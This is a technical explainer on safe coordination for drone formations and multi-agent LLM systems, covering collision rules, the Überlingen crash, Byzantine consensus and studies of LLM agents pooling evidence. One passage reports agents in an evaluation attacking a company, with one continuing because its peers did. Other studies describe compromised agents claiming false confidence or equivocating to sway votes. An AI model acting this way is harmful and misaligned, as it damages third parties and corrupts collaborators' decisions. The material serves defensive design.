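Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, published a set of rules called responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) in 2017. Instead of preparing for everything that other vehicles could physically do, a car assumes that they stay within stated limits. Its minimum distance from the car ahead is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

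where vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is the most it might accelerate during that time, b is the least it will then brake, and B is the most the front car can brake. If the result is negative, the minimum is zero.

If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the minimum distance is 40.4 m. It rises to 65.4 m if the front car could stop instantly, for instance by hitting a wall.

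The same calculation shows what close formation depends on. For a drone following another at 20 m/s, with a 0.1 s response, no acceleration and braking at 8 m/s², the required gap is:

| Assumption about the drone in front | Required gap |
|---|---|
| Brakes at up to 8 m/s² | 2 m |
| Brakes at up to 10 m/s² | 7 m |
| Can stop instantly | 27 m |

RSS also has rules for merging, right of way and places with poor visibility. If every car obeys them and the assumed limits hold, the cars never cause a collision. If a car breaks the rules, they help establish which car was responsible, but the others may still be unable to avoid a crash.

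### Matching manoeuvres in aircraft

Two airliners on a collision course can't stop, and whether one can safely climb or descend depends on what the other does, so one must climb while the other descends. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) issues these instructions to pilots as resolution advisories. According to FAA slides, the units on the two aircraft coordinate over a data link and repeat their calculations every second. If both select the same direction at once, a fixed rule based on their transponder addresses determines which one reverses.

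On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) records 71 deaths. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* lists them as 69 people on the Tupolev and both pilots of the Boeing.

The aircraft were both at about 36,000 feet. Learmount reported for FlightGlobal that the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and that they had begun to do so when they received a TCAS advisory to climb. They kept descending, the controller repeated his instruction, and they also ignored a later advisory to increase their climb. The Boeing's crew had immediately followed their own TCAS advisory to descend.

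| Instructions followed | Tupolev | Boeing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller's only | Descends | Stays level | Aircraft move apart vertically |
| TCAS only | Climbs | Descends | Aircraft move apart vertically |
| One crew follows each | Descends | Descends | Collision |

In the Überlingen collision, the controller and the onboard collision-avoidance system (TCAS) each had a workable plan, but one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS, which put both aircraft at the same height. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the investigators criticized the Swiss air traffic service and found the international rules on responding to advisories ambiguous. Pilots must now follow a TCAS advisory even if it contradicts the controller. The formation needs a similar rule, set before take-off, for which to follow when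 a drone's own monitor conflicts with the group's plan.

The TCAS software had a related weakness. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) describes a change, proposed in 2004, to how the system reverses an advisory when the other aircraft does not follow its own advisory. The Flight Safety Foundation explains that version 7.1 added reversals for this situation, so an aircraft in the Boeing's position could be told to climb instead. Newer equipment must also choose manoeuvres compatible with those of older units, so ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* presents the newer ACAS X as fully interoperable with version 7.1.

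### When the fallback is not safe

A fixed-wing aircraft falls if it stops, so its fallback must keep it moving. Vielmetti and colleagues tested their method on simulated vehicles moving at constant speed, with circling as the fallback. Every plan ends in a circle that keeps the required distance from the neighbours' circles. A fixed-wing drone flying at 20 m/s with a 45° bank would need a circle about 82 m across, and could circle only until its fuel or battery ran out.

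Stopping can also be dangerous on a road, as it was for the passengers of the Baidu robotaxis that halted in a middle lane in Wuhan. Reaching the hard shoulder is a better fallback, but the car then has to keep a gap available in every lane between it and the shoulder. Before entering a bridge without a shoulder, the car should confirm that it can reach the other end.

If every agent waits until it can move safely, they may all wait forever. In Vielmetti and colleagues' runs with 128 vehicles, none collided, but only 97% reached their goals, because some became deadlocked in a crowded area. Robust MADER had deadlocks in up to 1% of simulated runs. A fixed order of priority can break a deadlock. Hovering drones that don't already have one can agree on it while they wait, though their batteries limit how long they can take.

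A compromised drone can publish one trajectory and fly another. It can also send different trajectories to different neighbours, so that each leaves it room in a different place. Signed messages can prove that it sent conflicting trajectories, but they can't keep it out of space reserved for another drone. If it is flying 10 m to one side of a neighbour and accelerates towards it at 8 m/s², it reaches the neighbour in 1.6 s, less than the 2.5 s the neighbour needs to stop. It can also deliberately hit a drone that has already stopped.

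Assuming the worst of every neighbour is rarely practical. In Kim and colleagues' test with 30 robots, a method that treated neighbours as obstacles moving in the most dangerous way possible got only 5.1% of robots safely to their goals, and every trial had a violation. In a crowded space, such strict requirements can leave a robot with no permitted action. The hover fallback therefore relies on even the compromised drones staying out of reserved slots. A separate monitor on each drone could enforce this if an attacker who controls the drone's main computer can't change the monitor.

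### Choosing when no action is always safe

Suppose a drone has hovered so long that it can't reach its landing pad. It can land in a field, where someone may be hidden under the trees, or ditch in a lake. Hitting a person counts as a loss of €10 million, and the drone is worth €20,000.

| Action | Loss if the field is empty | Loss if someone is there | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land in the field | €0 | €10 million | €10 million |
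| Ditch in the lake | €20,000 | €20,000 | €20,000 |

The *minimax* rule is to choose the action with the smallest worst loss, which here is the lake. Minimizing the expected loss favors the lake only if the chance that someone is in the field exceeds 0.2%. At 0.1%, the field has an expected loss of €10,000, so it would be cheaper. Minimax can be wasteful when the worst case is very unlikely, but it needs no probabilities. This is useful when the probability comes from other drones' reports, because a liar could make the field seem empty.

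The drone might also be able to take a closer look. Suppose this costs €500 in battery wear and would reveal for certain whether anyone is there. At a 0.1% risk, the expected loss falls to €520, because the drone incurs the €500 every time but ditches only once in 1,000 times. More information doesn't reduce the expected loss if it can't change the choice or if it arrives after the battery is empty.

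Slowing down also gives the formation more time to collect reports and reach a decision. From 120 m away, a drone flying at 20 m/s has 4.75 s before it must brake to a stop. If it first slows to 10 m/s, it needs only 6.25 m to stop and has 10.75 s, a gain of six seconds.

Avoiding such situations is better still. Bresch-Pietri and Del Vecchio call the states from which no control can prevent an accident the *capture set*. A designer can find it by starting with the states that are already unsafe, adding every state in which every available action might lead to one already in the set, and repeating until there is nothing left to add. The controller then has to keep the system out of the whole set.

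Vielmetti and colleagues compared their method with an optimizing planner that had no guaranteed fallback, and that planner entered states with no safe move. With 16 vehicles, its safety score was 37.5% at the two shorter communication ranges and 75% at the longest. The stranded drone enters the capture set when its battery can no longer take it to a landing pad, so it should leave the formation while it still has enough charge for the trip, plus a margin for wind.

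## Language-model agents that pool evidence and vote

The methods described so far assume that an honest agent sends what it has observed and follows its protocol exactly. An agent built on a language model may do neither, even if nobody has compromised it. It can leave out the one fact that its neighbours lack, or keep changing its proposal until time runs out.

### Facts that only one agent holds

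Psychologists use a task called a *hidden profile* to test how well groups combine evidence. The facts that everyone shares point to a wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only by combining facts that its members hold individually. Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) used this design to build HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks for language models, in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*.

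In one task, four community leaders must evacuate a village to North Hill, East Town or West City. All four know that West City's hotels have supplies, that East Town offers shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each leader also has one fact that the others lack.

| Leader | Fact that only this leader has | What it means when combined |
|---|---|---|
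| 1 | The river is just below the bridge to West City | With leader 2's fact: the bridge is about to flood |
| 2 | A dam upstream will release water in a minute | With leader 1's fact: the bridge is about to flood |
| 3 | The supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town | With leader 4's fact: the tunnel route is blocked |
| 4 | A massive fire has blocked the supply truck | With leader 3's fact: the tunnel route is blocked |

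The right answer is North Hill, which cars can still reach by its driveway. Nobody tells the leaders that their facts differ. Any of the four can mention a shared fact, but each unshared fact is known to only one of them. If every leader mentioned one of its eight facts at random, the chance of all four unshared facts being mentioned in the same round would be 1 in 4,096.

Li and colleagues wrote three tasks by hand, adapted five from studies of human groups, and had GPT-4.1 generate 200 more. They kept 57 of the generated tasks. In these, GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly at least 80% of the time when they had all the facts and at most 20% of the time when they had only their own.

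Each of 15 models then attempted every task ten times. After discussion, agents that each started with only some of the facts chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1% in groups and 98.1% alone. Stronger individual reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning had the largest gap between group and solo accuracy, 75 percentage points.

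People also find these tasks hard. Li and colleagues tested three of them with 96 participants, who worked in groups of four and had 15 minutes to chat.

| Share choosing correctly, three tasks | People | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Own facts only, before discussion | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| Own facts only, after discussion | 38.5% | 23.3% |
| All facts, before discussion | 60.4% | 73.3% |

Larger groups did worse in tests with GPT-4.1. Accuracy after discussion was 51.4% with three agents and 2.3% with seven, the size of the drone formation. The decline was uneven, with accuracy rising from 18.0% with five agents to 28.3% with six. Each group size had its own tasks, and sizes above four had only five tasks each. Larger groups also have more essential facts to share. If each fact had an 80% chance of being mentioned, all of them would be mentioned 51% of the time with three agents and 21% with seven,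 a much smaller drop than the one measured.

To find out where the groups failed, Li and colleagues attached all of each agent's facts to its first message, so that the agent no longer chose what to share. This raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on 18 tasks from 3.7% to 92.6%, which shows that the agents could combine the facts once they had them.

Instructing the agents to share everything worked less well. It raised GPT-4.1's score on the three hand-written tasks to 46.7%, about twice its usual score. Accuracy fell when the agents talked for longer, from 23.3% after 15 rounds to 13.3% after 20. In weaker groups, agents often endorsed an early favourite before anyone had mentioned the facts against it.

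### Structuring the discussion

Seven drones can send one another every altitude reading, so they have no need to choose which to mention. Agents that hold long documents or days of logs may have to be selective. Li and colleagues tested a short protocol for this case, which does not reveal that the agents' facts differ:

1. Exchange: in each of two rounds, every agent shares one or two facts relevant to the decision and gives one reason why the leading option may be wrong.
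2. Decide: every agent summarizes the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, then votes.

| Model, 18 tasks | Ordinary discussion | Structured protocol | All facts attached automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.7% | 80.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.3% | 72.7% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4.3% | 74.3% | Not tested |

The gain may be smaller on the full benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.0% in ordinary discussion across all 65 tasks, compared with 17.3% on the 18 tasks in the table, so either those 18 were unusually hard or the set-up differed.

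Asking for objections is also different from appointing a dissenter. When Li and colleagues told one agent in four to argue against the others, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 23.3% to 49.2%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 88.9% to 30.6%. A designer would have to test this technique on the model they plan to use.

Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, presented a system in August 2026 that adapts the discussion as it goes. A controller outside the group decides who speaks next and for what purpose:

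1. Every agent reports a probability for each possible answer.
2. The system measures the group's uncertainty and disagreement, the length of the discussion, and whether the last message added evidence or repeated old points. It also checks for confidence that has formed early on little evidence.
3. The controller chooses one of four moves: challenge the leading answer, clarify a disagreement, ask for new evidence, or bring in a quiet agent.
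4. For a challenge or clarification, the agent whose probabilities differ most from the group's speaks. For the other two moves, the agent that has spoken least does.

On HiddenBench, a controller that used fixed thresholds was the most accurate on average. It reached 83% across 12 models, compared with 26% when agents simply took turns and 70% when they had all the facts but did not discuss them. Controllers that used a language model to choose the moves reached 80%. On a second set of tasks, about planning group travel, fixed thresholds raised accuracy less, from 50% to 65%.

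The problem persists in newer models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a 2026 model, answered 95.4% of tasks correctly when given all the facts, but only 43.1% when its agents took turns. With the fixed thresholds, it answered every task correctly.

Consilience also has a statistical guarantee. Before making a move, it tries all available moves from the same point and scores the resulting discussions. It then checks that the chosen move is not much worse than the best one, using a threshold set from earlier discussions. The guarantee covers only this score, which rewards certainty and new evidence, and not whether the final answer is correct. The trials also require extra messages. The same fixed thresholds averaged 82% accuracy on these models without the check, so the check probably contributed little.

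All the agents in these tests were honest. A compromised agent could report extreme probabilities so that the system would pick it to speak whenever the controller requested a challenge or clarification.

### Agreeing on an integer

Agents may fail to agree even when they have no evidence to combine and no preference about the outcome. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each honest agent a random starting value between 0 and 50. In each round, every agent sent all the others a proposed integer with a written justification, then voted to stop or continue. The game ended when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. Consensus counted as valid if all the honest agents held the same value and one of them had started with it.

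Berdoz and colleagues ran 600 games without attackers, and 41.6% ended in valid consensus. A few lines of ordinary code would have reached valid consensus every time, in one round, by having each agent send its starting value to the others and adopt the lowest.

| Games without attackers | Valid consensus |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompt mentions possible attackers | 59.1% |
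| Qwen3-14B, prompt does not mention attackers | 75.4% |
| Four agents, both models | 46.6% |
| Sixteen agents, both models | 33.3% |

Mentioning nonexistent attackers lowered the success rate by 16 percentage points and roughly doubled the time agents took to agree. A designer who tries to make agents careful could therefore make them less likely to reach a decision.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four attackers to a group of eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. Valid consensus became rarer, mainly because games timed out. The honest agents seldom stopped on an invalid result. The voting rule made delay easy, because with four attackers among 12 agents, all eight honest agents had to vote to stop. A timeout would make the drones hover, so these attackers would mostly cause needless hovering.

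Anand and Pappas ran a similar game with 15 honest agents using Llama 3.2 3B, a small model. The attackers tried to split the group by proposing very high or very low integers. In some runs, ordinary code applied the trimming rule from approximate agreement, discarding the highest and lowest proposals before each honest agent saw them. The table gives the share of ten trials in which all the honest agents ended with the same value. Temperature controls how random a model's output is.

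| Temperature | Attackers | Without trimming | With trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 80% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 4 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 4 | 0% | 90% |

Without trimming, extra rounds did not help the agents against six attackers. They failed in every trial, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

Trimming raised agreement from 60% to 100% even when there were no attackers and the filter was set for six. Removing six proposals from each end left each agent with only two or three values from the middle of the range, which left little room for disagreement.

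The filter also kept working with more attackers than the classical guarantee allows, because the attackers did not know about the filter and stayed near the ends of the range, where trimming removes them. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an attacker could evade it by proposing values within the range of the honest agents' values. The guarantee also requires each agent to calculate its next value with a fixed formula. A language model can return any integer after reading the trimmed list, so the guarantee does not apply and the near-perfect results are only empirical.

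Both experiments have other limits. The models had between 3 and 14 billion parameters, so their failure rates may not apply to the strongest current models. The agents had no stake in the result, whereas a drone low on battery might have reason to prefer passing. Berdoz and colleagues' attackers had to send the same message to everyone, so they could not equivocate. The samples were also small. Berdoz and colleagues ran each setting with attackers 25 times. The ten successes in ten trials in the table above are consistent with a true success rate as low as 72%.

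### Trimming plans and explanations

Trimming works on numbers because they have an order. Seven altitudes have a highest, a lowest and a middle, and any value between two honest readings is about as accurate as they are. Plans lack these properties. If some drones propose passing under the helicopter, some propose passing over it and others propose hovering, none of these is the highest plan, and a path midway between passing under and passing over would hit the helicopter.

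Designers can get around this in several ways, each with its own weakness:

- Fixed options: agents choose from a list prepared in advance, and code counts the votes. With seven drones and two liars, a plan needs five votes. Any good plan that is missing from the list can't win.
- Extracted numbers: each agent sends the altitude, time and position behind its conclusion as separate fields, and code trims or fuses them. The rest of the explanation has no effect on the result.
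- Scores: several agents rate each text, and code combines the ratings with a method that limits extreme values. This limits what a dishonest judge can do, but a false explanation can still win if it persuades the honest judges.

Explanations also give attackers a way to persuade other agents. In Berdoz and colleagues' game, attackers could attach a cooperative-sounding justification to every value. Anand and Pappas's agents exchanged only integers, so trimming an attacker's proposal removed all its influence for that round.

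### Who judges an answer

A designer who uses code to combine ratings has to decide who supplies them. Lee, Yun and colleagues compare two options in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026).

In CP-WBFT, an earlier method by Zheng and colleagues, each agent reports how confident it is in its own answer, and the others favour answers with high confidence. Lee and colleagues point out that a liar can claim complete confidence. Weighting altimeter readings by the accuracy each sender claims has the same weakness.

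In their own method, Self-Anchored Consensus, the receiver does the rating and ignores any confidence that the sender claims. In each round, an agent:

1. uses its own model to score every neighbour's answer, and its own, from 0 to 1
2. takes the answers that scored below its own and discards up to F of the lowest, where F is the number of unreliable neighbours the design allows for
3. revises its answer using the rest, or keeps it if none is better.

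Suppose an agent scores its own answer 0.7 and its six neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With F = 3, it discards the three lowest-scoring answers and considers the other three neighbours' answers when revising.

Lee and colleagues require the network to be (F + 1)-robust, so that agents still have enough links after discarding messages. Seven fully linked agents are 4-robust, which is the minimum for F = 3. This requirement is weaker than the (2F + 1)-robustness that guarantees convergence when agents trim numbers from both ends, and it does not guarantee that the honest agents finish with the same answer.

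They tested both methods on questions with known answers, using groups of seven agents. Each group had four strong honest agents, and the table shows their accuracy before and after six rounds with all agents linked. In the last test, the other three agents were attackers. In the rest, one was an attacker and two were honest agents with weaker models. The attackers sent a weak model's answers and claimed a confidence of 1.0.

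| Questions | Strong agents' model | CP-WBFT | Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mathematics problems | GPT-4o mini | 81% to 50% | 81% to 78% |
| 30 commonsense questions | GPT-5 | 85% to 17% | 83% to 82% |
| AIME 2025, a mathematics competition | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78% to 0% | 74% to 67% |
| HMMT-25, a mathematics competition | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% to 10% | 100% to 93% |

These figures for CP-WBFT come from a competing method's developers, who chose an attack that targets CP-WBFT's weak point. The figures still show how much damage a false claim of confidence can do, even to a 2026 frontier model.

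The new method mostly limited the damage and did not make strong agents more accurate in these four tests. In the last test, the strong agents would have kept their perfect score by ignoring the other agents. Weaker agents sometimes became more accurate, as on the 100 mathematics problems, where their accuracy rose from 26% to 34%.

When the receiver judges the answers, the result also depends on the receiver's ability. An overconfident agent with a wrong answer may give correct answers low scores and discard them. The attackers in these tests did not design false answers to get high scores from the receiver, so the results do not show how well the method would resist such answers. The method also requires many model calls, since seven agents make 7 × (1 + 2 × 6) = 91 calls for each question.

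Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, separate the agents that answer from those that judge. In this system, DecentLLMs, there is no leader for an attacker to target:

1. Worker agents answer the question independently.
2. Evaluator agents rate each answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as factual errors and faulty logic.
3. The evaluators send one another their ratings by reliable broadcast, which prevents a liar from sending different ratings to different evaluators.
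4. Code combines the ratings of each answer with a geometric median, the point whose total distance from all the ratings is smallest. The answer with the highest combined score wins.

Like an ordinary median, the geometric median limits the effect of extreme values as long as fewer than half of the evaluators lie. In one of Jo and Park's examples, eight honest evaluators rate ten answers, and the dishonest evaluators give 100 to a false answer and zero to the rest. With six dishonest evaluators, plain averages put the false answer ahead of the best one, 56 to 51. The geometric median still picked the right answer, and failed only when a seventh joined.

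The same example shows how unreliable honest ratings can be. One correct answer received scores between 19 and 100, and a wrong one finished fourth out of ten, ahead of two correct ones. The false answer was easy to spot because Jo and Park created it by inserting advertisements and changing numbers. A subtler lie could score well with some honest evaluators, and so need fewer dishonest evaluators to win.

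DecentLLMs answered 71 of 100 difficult multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 64 and 50 for two systems that vote on a leader's answer. Jo and Park simulated the leader-based systems rather than running them, and assumed that leaders would propose the worst answer that could still get enough votes. DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds to reach a decision, long enough for the drones to fly 4.4 km. It took that long however many evaluators were dishonest, while the leader-based systems slowed down with each dishonest leader.

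| Method | Who rates an answer | How a liar can influence the result |
|---|---|---|
| CP-WBFT | The agent that sent it | Claim complete confidence |
| Self-Anchored Consensus | Each agent that receives it | Write a false answer that the receiver's model rates highly |
| DecentLLMs | A separate group of evaluators | Persuade honest evaluators, or control at least half of the group |

### Dividing the work between models and code

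In these experiments, models were often good at judging evidence once they had it, but much less reliable at deciding what to share, when to stop and whether everyone had agreed. Ordinary code can do those last three jobs exactly. If the drones carried language models, the designer could divide the work as follows.

| Job | Language model | Ordinary code |
|---|---|---|
| Share evidence | Describes what the camera shows in fixed fields | Adds the time and a signature, and sends every report to every drone |
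| Check the altitude | None | Widens old reports, limits false ones and applies the 115 m rule |
| Choose a plan | Proposes a plan and raises objections | Rejects plans that break the rule and counts the votes |
| End the discussion | None | Keeps the deadline and starts the hover |

Sending every report automatically matches the test in which GPT-4.1's accuracy rose to 92.6%. Concord follows the same principle by refreshing outdated files without relying on the agent to reread them. Protection against liars also belongs in the code, because a warning in the prompt can stop honest agents from agreeing. Berdoz and colleagues measured that effect only without attackers, so a warning might still be worthwhile when attackers are present.

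Code also has to prevent accidental equivocation. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so a drone that queries its model again after a lost message might send "pass" to one neighbour and "hover" to another. The code should query the model once, store and sign the answer, and resend that copy. For the same reason, drones can't check a neighbour's answer by rerunning the model, the way they can recompute a trimmed mean, so they have to agree on the signed answer. Their votes may also be less independent than they seem, since seven copies of one model can make the same mistakes.

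Flagg and Hernandez-Vargas (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Approach for Resource-Aware Consensus in Multi-Agent AI*, also let the surrounding code control the resources a discussion uses. Their code measures how far apart the agents' positions are. It links every agent to every other while this disagreement is above a threshold, and switches to a ring, which has fewer links, when the disagreement falls below it. If the disagreement starts at D and each round multiplies it by λ, agreement to within ε takes k rounds, where k is the smallest whole number for which λᵏD ≤ ε.

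Suppose the agents' disagreement must fall from 0.8 to 0.05. If every agent is linked to every other, each round halves the disagreement and uses 10,000 tokens. If the agents are linked in a ring, each round reduces it by a fifth and uses 2,000 tokens.

| Links | Rounds | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent to every other | 4 | 40,000 |
| Ring | 13 | 26,000 |
| All links until disagreement reaches 0.2, then a ring | 9 | 34,000 |

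The code can therefore calculate before the discussion whether the budget is sufficient. The calculation assumes that all messages arrive without delay and agents change their positions by weighted averaging. Language models may not behave this way, so the code still needs a hard limit on tokens and time.

The drone formation has even less time. In the earlier example, the drones could wait 3.0 s for a decision, and two compromised leaders could use up 1.9 s of that. A model that took 2 s to answer could not take part in every step of the protocol. The models should finish their proposals and objections beforehand, leaving only signed messages for the last few seconds.

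A model's objection could stop a pass, but its approval should never override the altitude check. This rule keeps a persuasive but false explanation from sending the formation under a low helicopter, but it also lets one compromised drone make the formation hover by objecting every time. Requiring three objections would ensure that at least one came from an honest drone, but the formation would ignore a cable that only one drone had seen, much as the HiddenBench groups missed facts that only one agent held. The drones could instead require each objection to give the hazard's type and position, so that neighbours that have time can point their cameras at it. If the neighbours can't check before the deadline, the formation should hover.

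## Testing whether the system is safe

Every guarantee for the formation assumes that at most two of the seven drones fail at once. No protocol can enforce this assumption. Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!*, point out that more agents than the assumed limit can always fail, so every such guarantee holds only with some probability.

### Choosing f

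Suppose each of seven drones independently has a 5% chance of failing during a flight. More than two then fail in about 0.4% of flights. If a common cause, such as a bad software update, also makes all seven fail in 1% of flights, the figure rises to about 1.4%.

| Formation | More than f fail, independent failures only | More than f fail, with the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 7 drones, f = 2, each fails 5% of the time | 0.38% | 1.37% |
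| 10 drones, f = 3, each fails 5% of the time | 0.10% | 1.10% |
| 7 drones, f = 2, each fails 1% of the time | 0.003% | 1.00% |

Adding drones or improving each one hardly helps while the common cause of failure remains. The designer should therefore list everything the drones share before choosing f. Frank and colleagues note that failures cluster around software rollouts, sudden changes in workload and newly discovered security holes.

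Weather can also make many drones fail together. On 14 July 2023, an operator launched 500 drones for a light show over Melbourne's Victoria Harbour and lost more than 400 of them, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Docklands drone swarm accident highlights importance of system knowledge, active alerting* (2025). DroneXL (2025) reports that the wind at times reached double the drones' limit of 8 m/s, and that the pilot had put the swarm in a hold. Such wind would also threaten the formation's fallback, because every drone could lose the ability to hover at once.

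A single number can't show which drones are likely to fail together. *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus under a Generalized Fault Model* (2012) replaces f with a list of the sets of agents that may fail in the same run. Suppose drones 1 to 3 share an altimeter design and the other four have nothing in common. The list is then {1, 2, 3}, {4}, {5}, {6} and {7}. By the three-generals argument, exact agreement without signatures is possible only if no three sets on the list together include every drone. Here three sets include at most five drones, so a formation of seven is enough, whereas f = 3 would require ten.

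Larger quorums can also help when a wrong decision is worse than no decision. Frank and colleagues calculated that with four machines, each failing 1% of the time, Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance is safe 99.94% of the time. With five machines and quorums of four instead of three, that rises to 99.999%. The chance of reaching decisions falls from 99.94% to 99.90%. Their calculation assumes independent failures, so it doesn't cover a fault that affects every machine.

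### Programs that fail together

One defence against shared software faults is N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a version of the same program and the system follows the majority output. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each version had passed 200 random tests, all 27 ran on the same million inputs.

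The versions were individually very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 126 would be expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. In one shared mistake, programmers checking whether three points lay on a line considered an angle of 0° but forgot 180°. Versions from different universities also failed together.

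Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing it. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, recently repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, with a similar result. They gave the agents the same specification and obtained 48 working versions in three programming languages, which failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected. Many versions, in all three languages, used the circle through three points where the specification required the smallest circle containing them.

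Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed. However, 10,296 of these contained at least two of the 27 versions, out of 48, that never failed on their own, so they show only that two correct programs can outvote a faulty one.

### Language models that make the same mistake

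*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) includes a comparison of 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

Shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best model scored 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but voting could not identify which one. Models also share errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with the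 0.1 to 0.3 typically found between human forecasters.

Groups built from one model gain the least from voting. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently, but only 24% when one model had written all five. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, and failures overlapped more on extreme inputs. The single-model groups were still right more often, 94% of the time compared with 91% for mixed groups, possibly because strong models supplied more of the programs that passed the initial tests. Adding weaker models for variety can therefore reduce overall accuracy.

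Suppose seven drones run copies of the same model, and each copy misreads 10% of camera images. If the errors were independent, a majority of the seven would be wrong about 0.3% of the time. If half of each copy's errors were common to all seven, the majority would be wrong at least 5% of the time. For these shared errors, the designer should count the seven copies as a single source and compare their conclusions with a different source, such as altimeter readings.

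Buying models from different companies doesn't guarantee that they will make different errors, so the designer has to measure how much the models differ. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) describes a test that needs only the models' outputs. It measures how much better two models' answers compress together than separately, after allowing for how often each character appears. Across 38 models, the most different pairs had about half as many excess shared errors as the most similar pairs. Tieman and Markou have not yet tested whether choosing dissimilar models improves the result of a vote among them.

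Errors can also spread through messages. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation. One agent reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing so. Anderson recommends using monitors from a different model family and notes that developers' published evaluations rarely test groups of agents. The seven drones need to be tested together, even if each behaves well alone.

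### Checking the stated uncertainty

The first test concerns the estimates, because every later decision uses them. The normalised estimation error squared, or NEES, compares an estimate's real error with its stated covariance P:

NEES = (x − x̂)ᵀ P⁻¹ (x − x̂)

Here x is the true state and x̂ is the estimate. If the estimate is unbiased and P is correct, the expected NEES equals the number of quantities in x. For altitude alone, NEES is the squared error divided by the stated variance, and it should average 1.

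A higher average means the drones are overconfident. In the earlier double-counting example, the stated variance was 1 and the real variance 1.5, so NEES would average 1.5. Random variation can hide this in a short test. With normally distributed errors, a correct estimator's average stays below 1.35 in 95% of tests with 50 independent runs, and below 1.17 with 200 runs. Using those limits, 50 runs would catch the double counting about two-thirds of the time, and 200 runs about 99% of the time.

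An average NEES below 1 is normal for conservative methods such as covariance intersection, but a very low one suggests the drones will often hover unnecessarily. Testers should calculate NEES separately for fresh and old reports, since caution in one group can hide overconfidence in the other. For hard limits such as ±4 m, a single true altitude outside the range disproves the limit.

The true altitude must come from a separate, more accurate instrument. If that instrument uses the same pressure correction as the drones, the test will miss any error in the correction.

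### Searching for forbidden states

A model checker is a program that explores every state a simplified protocol can reach. If it finds a forbidden state, it gives the sequence of steps that led there. For the formation, forbidden states include:

- one honest drone has decided to pass and another has decided to hover on the same proposal
- a drone is too close to the helicopter's path to stop and has no decision to pass
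- two drones hold the same slot.

The number of possible states grows quickly with the number of drones. If each drone has ten internal states, seven drones have 10 million combinations. They also have 42 one-way links, and if each link may or may not be carrying a message, the total is multiplied by about 4 trillion. So designers often start with four drones and one liar, which can expose many errors but doesn't prove that a larger formation is safe.

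Testers can check their model by adding a known mistake. If they reduce the quorum from five to four, two quorums may have only a liar in common, and honest drones can reach opposite decisions. If the checker doesn't find this failure, the model probably leaves out equivocation.

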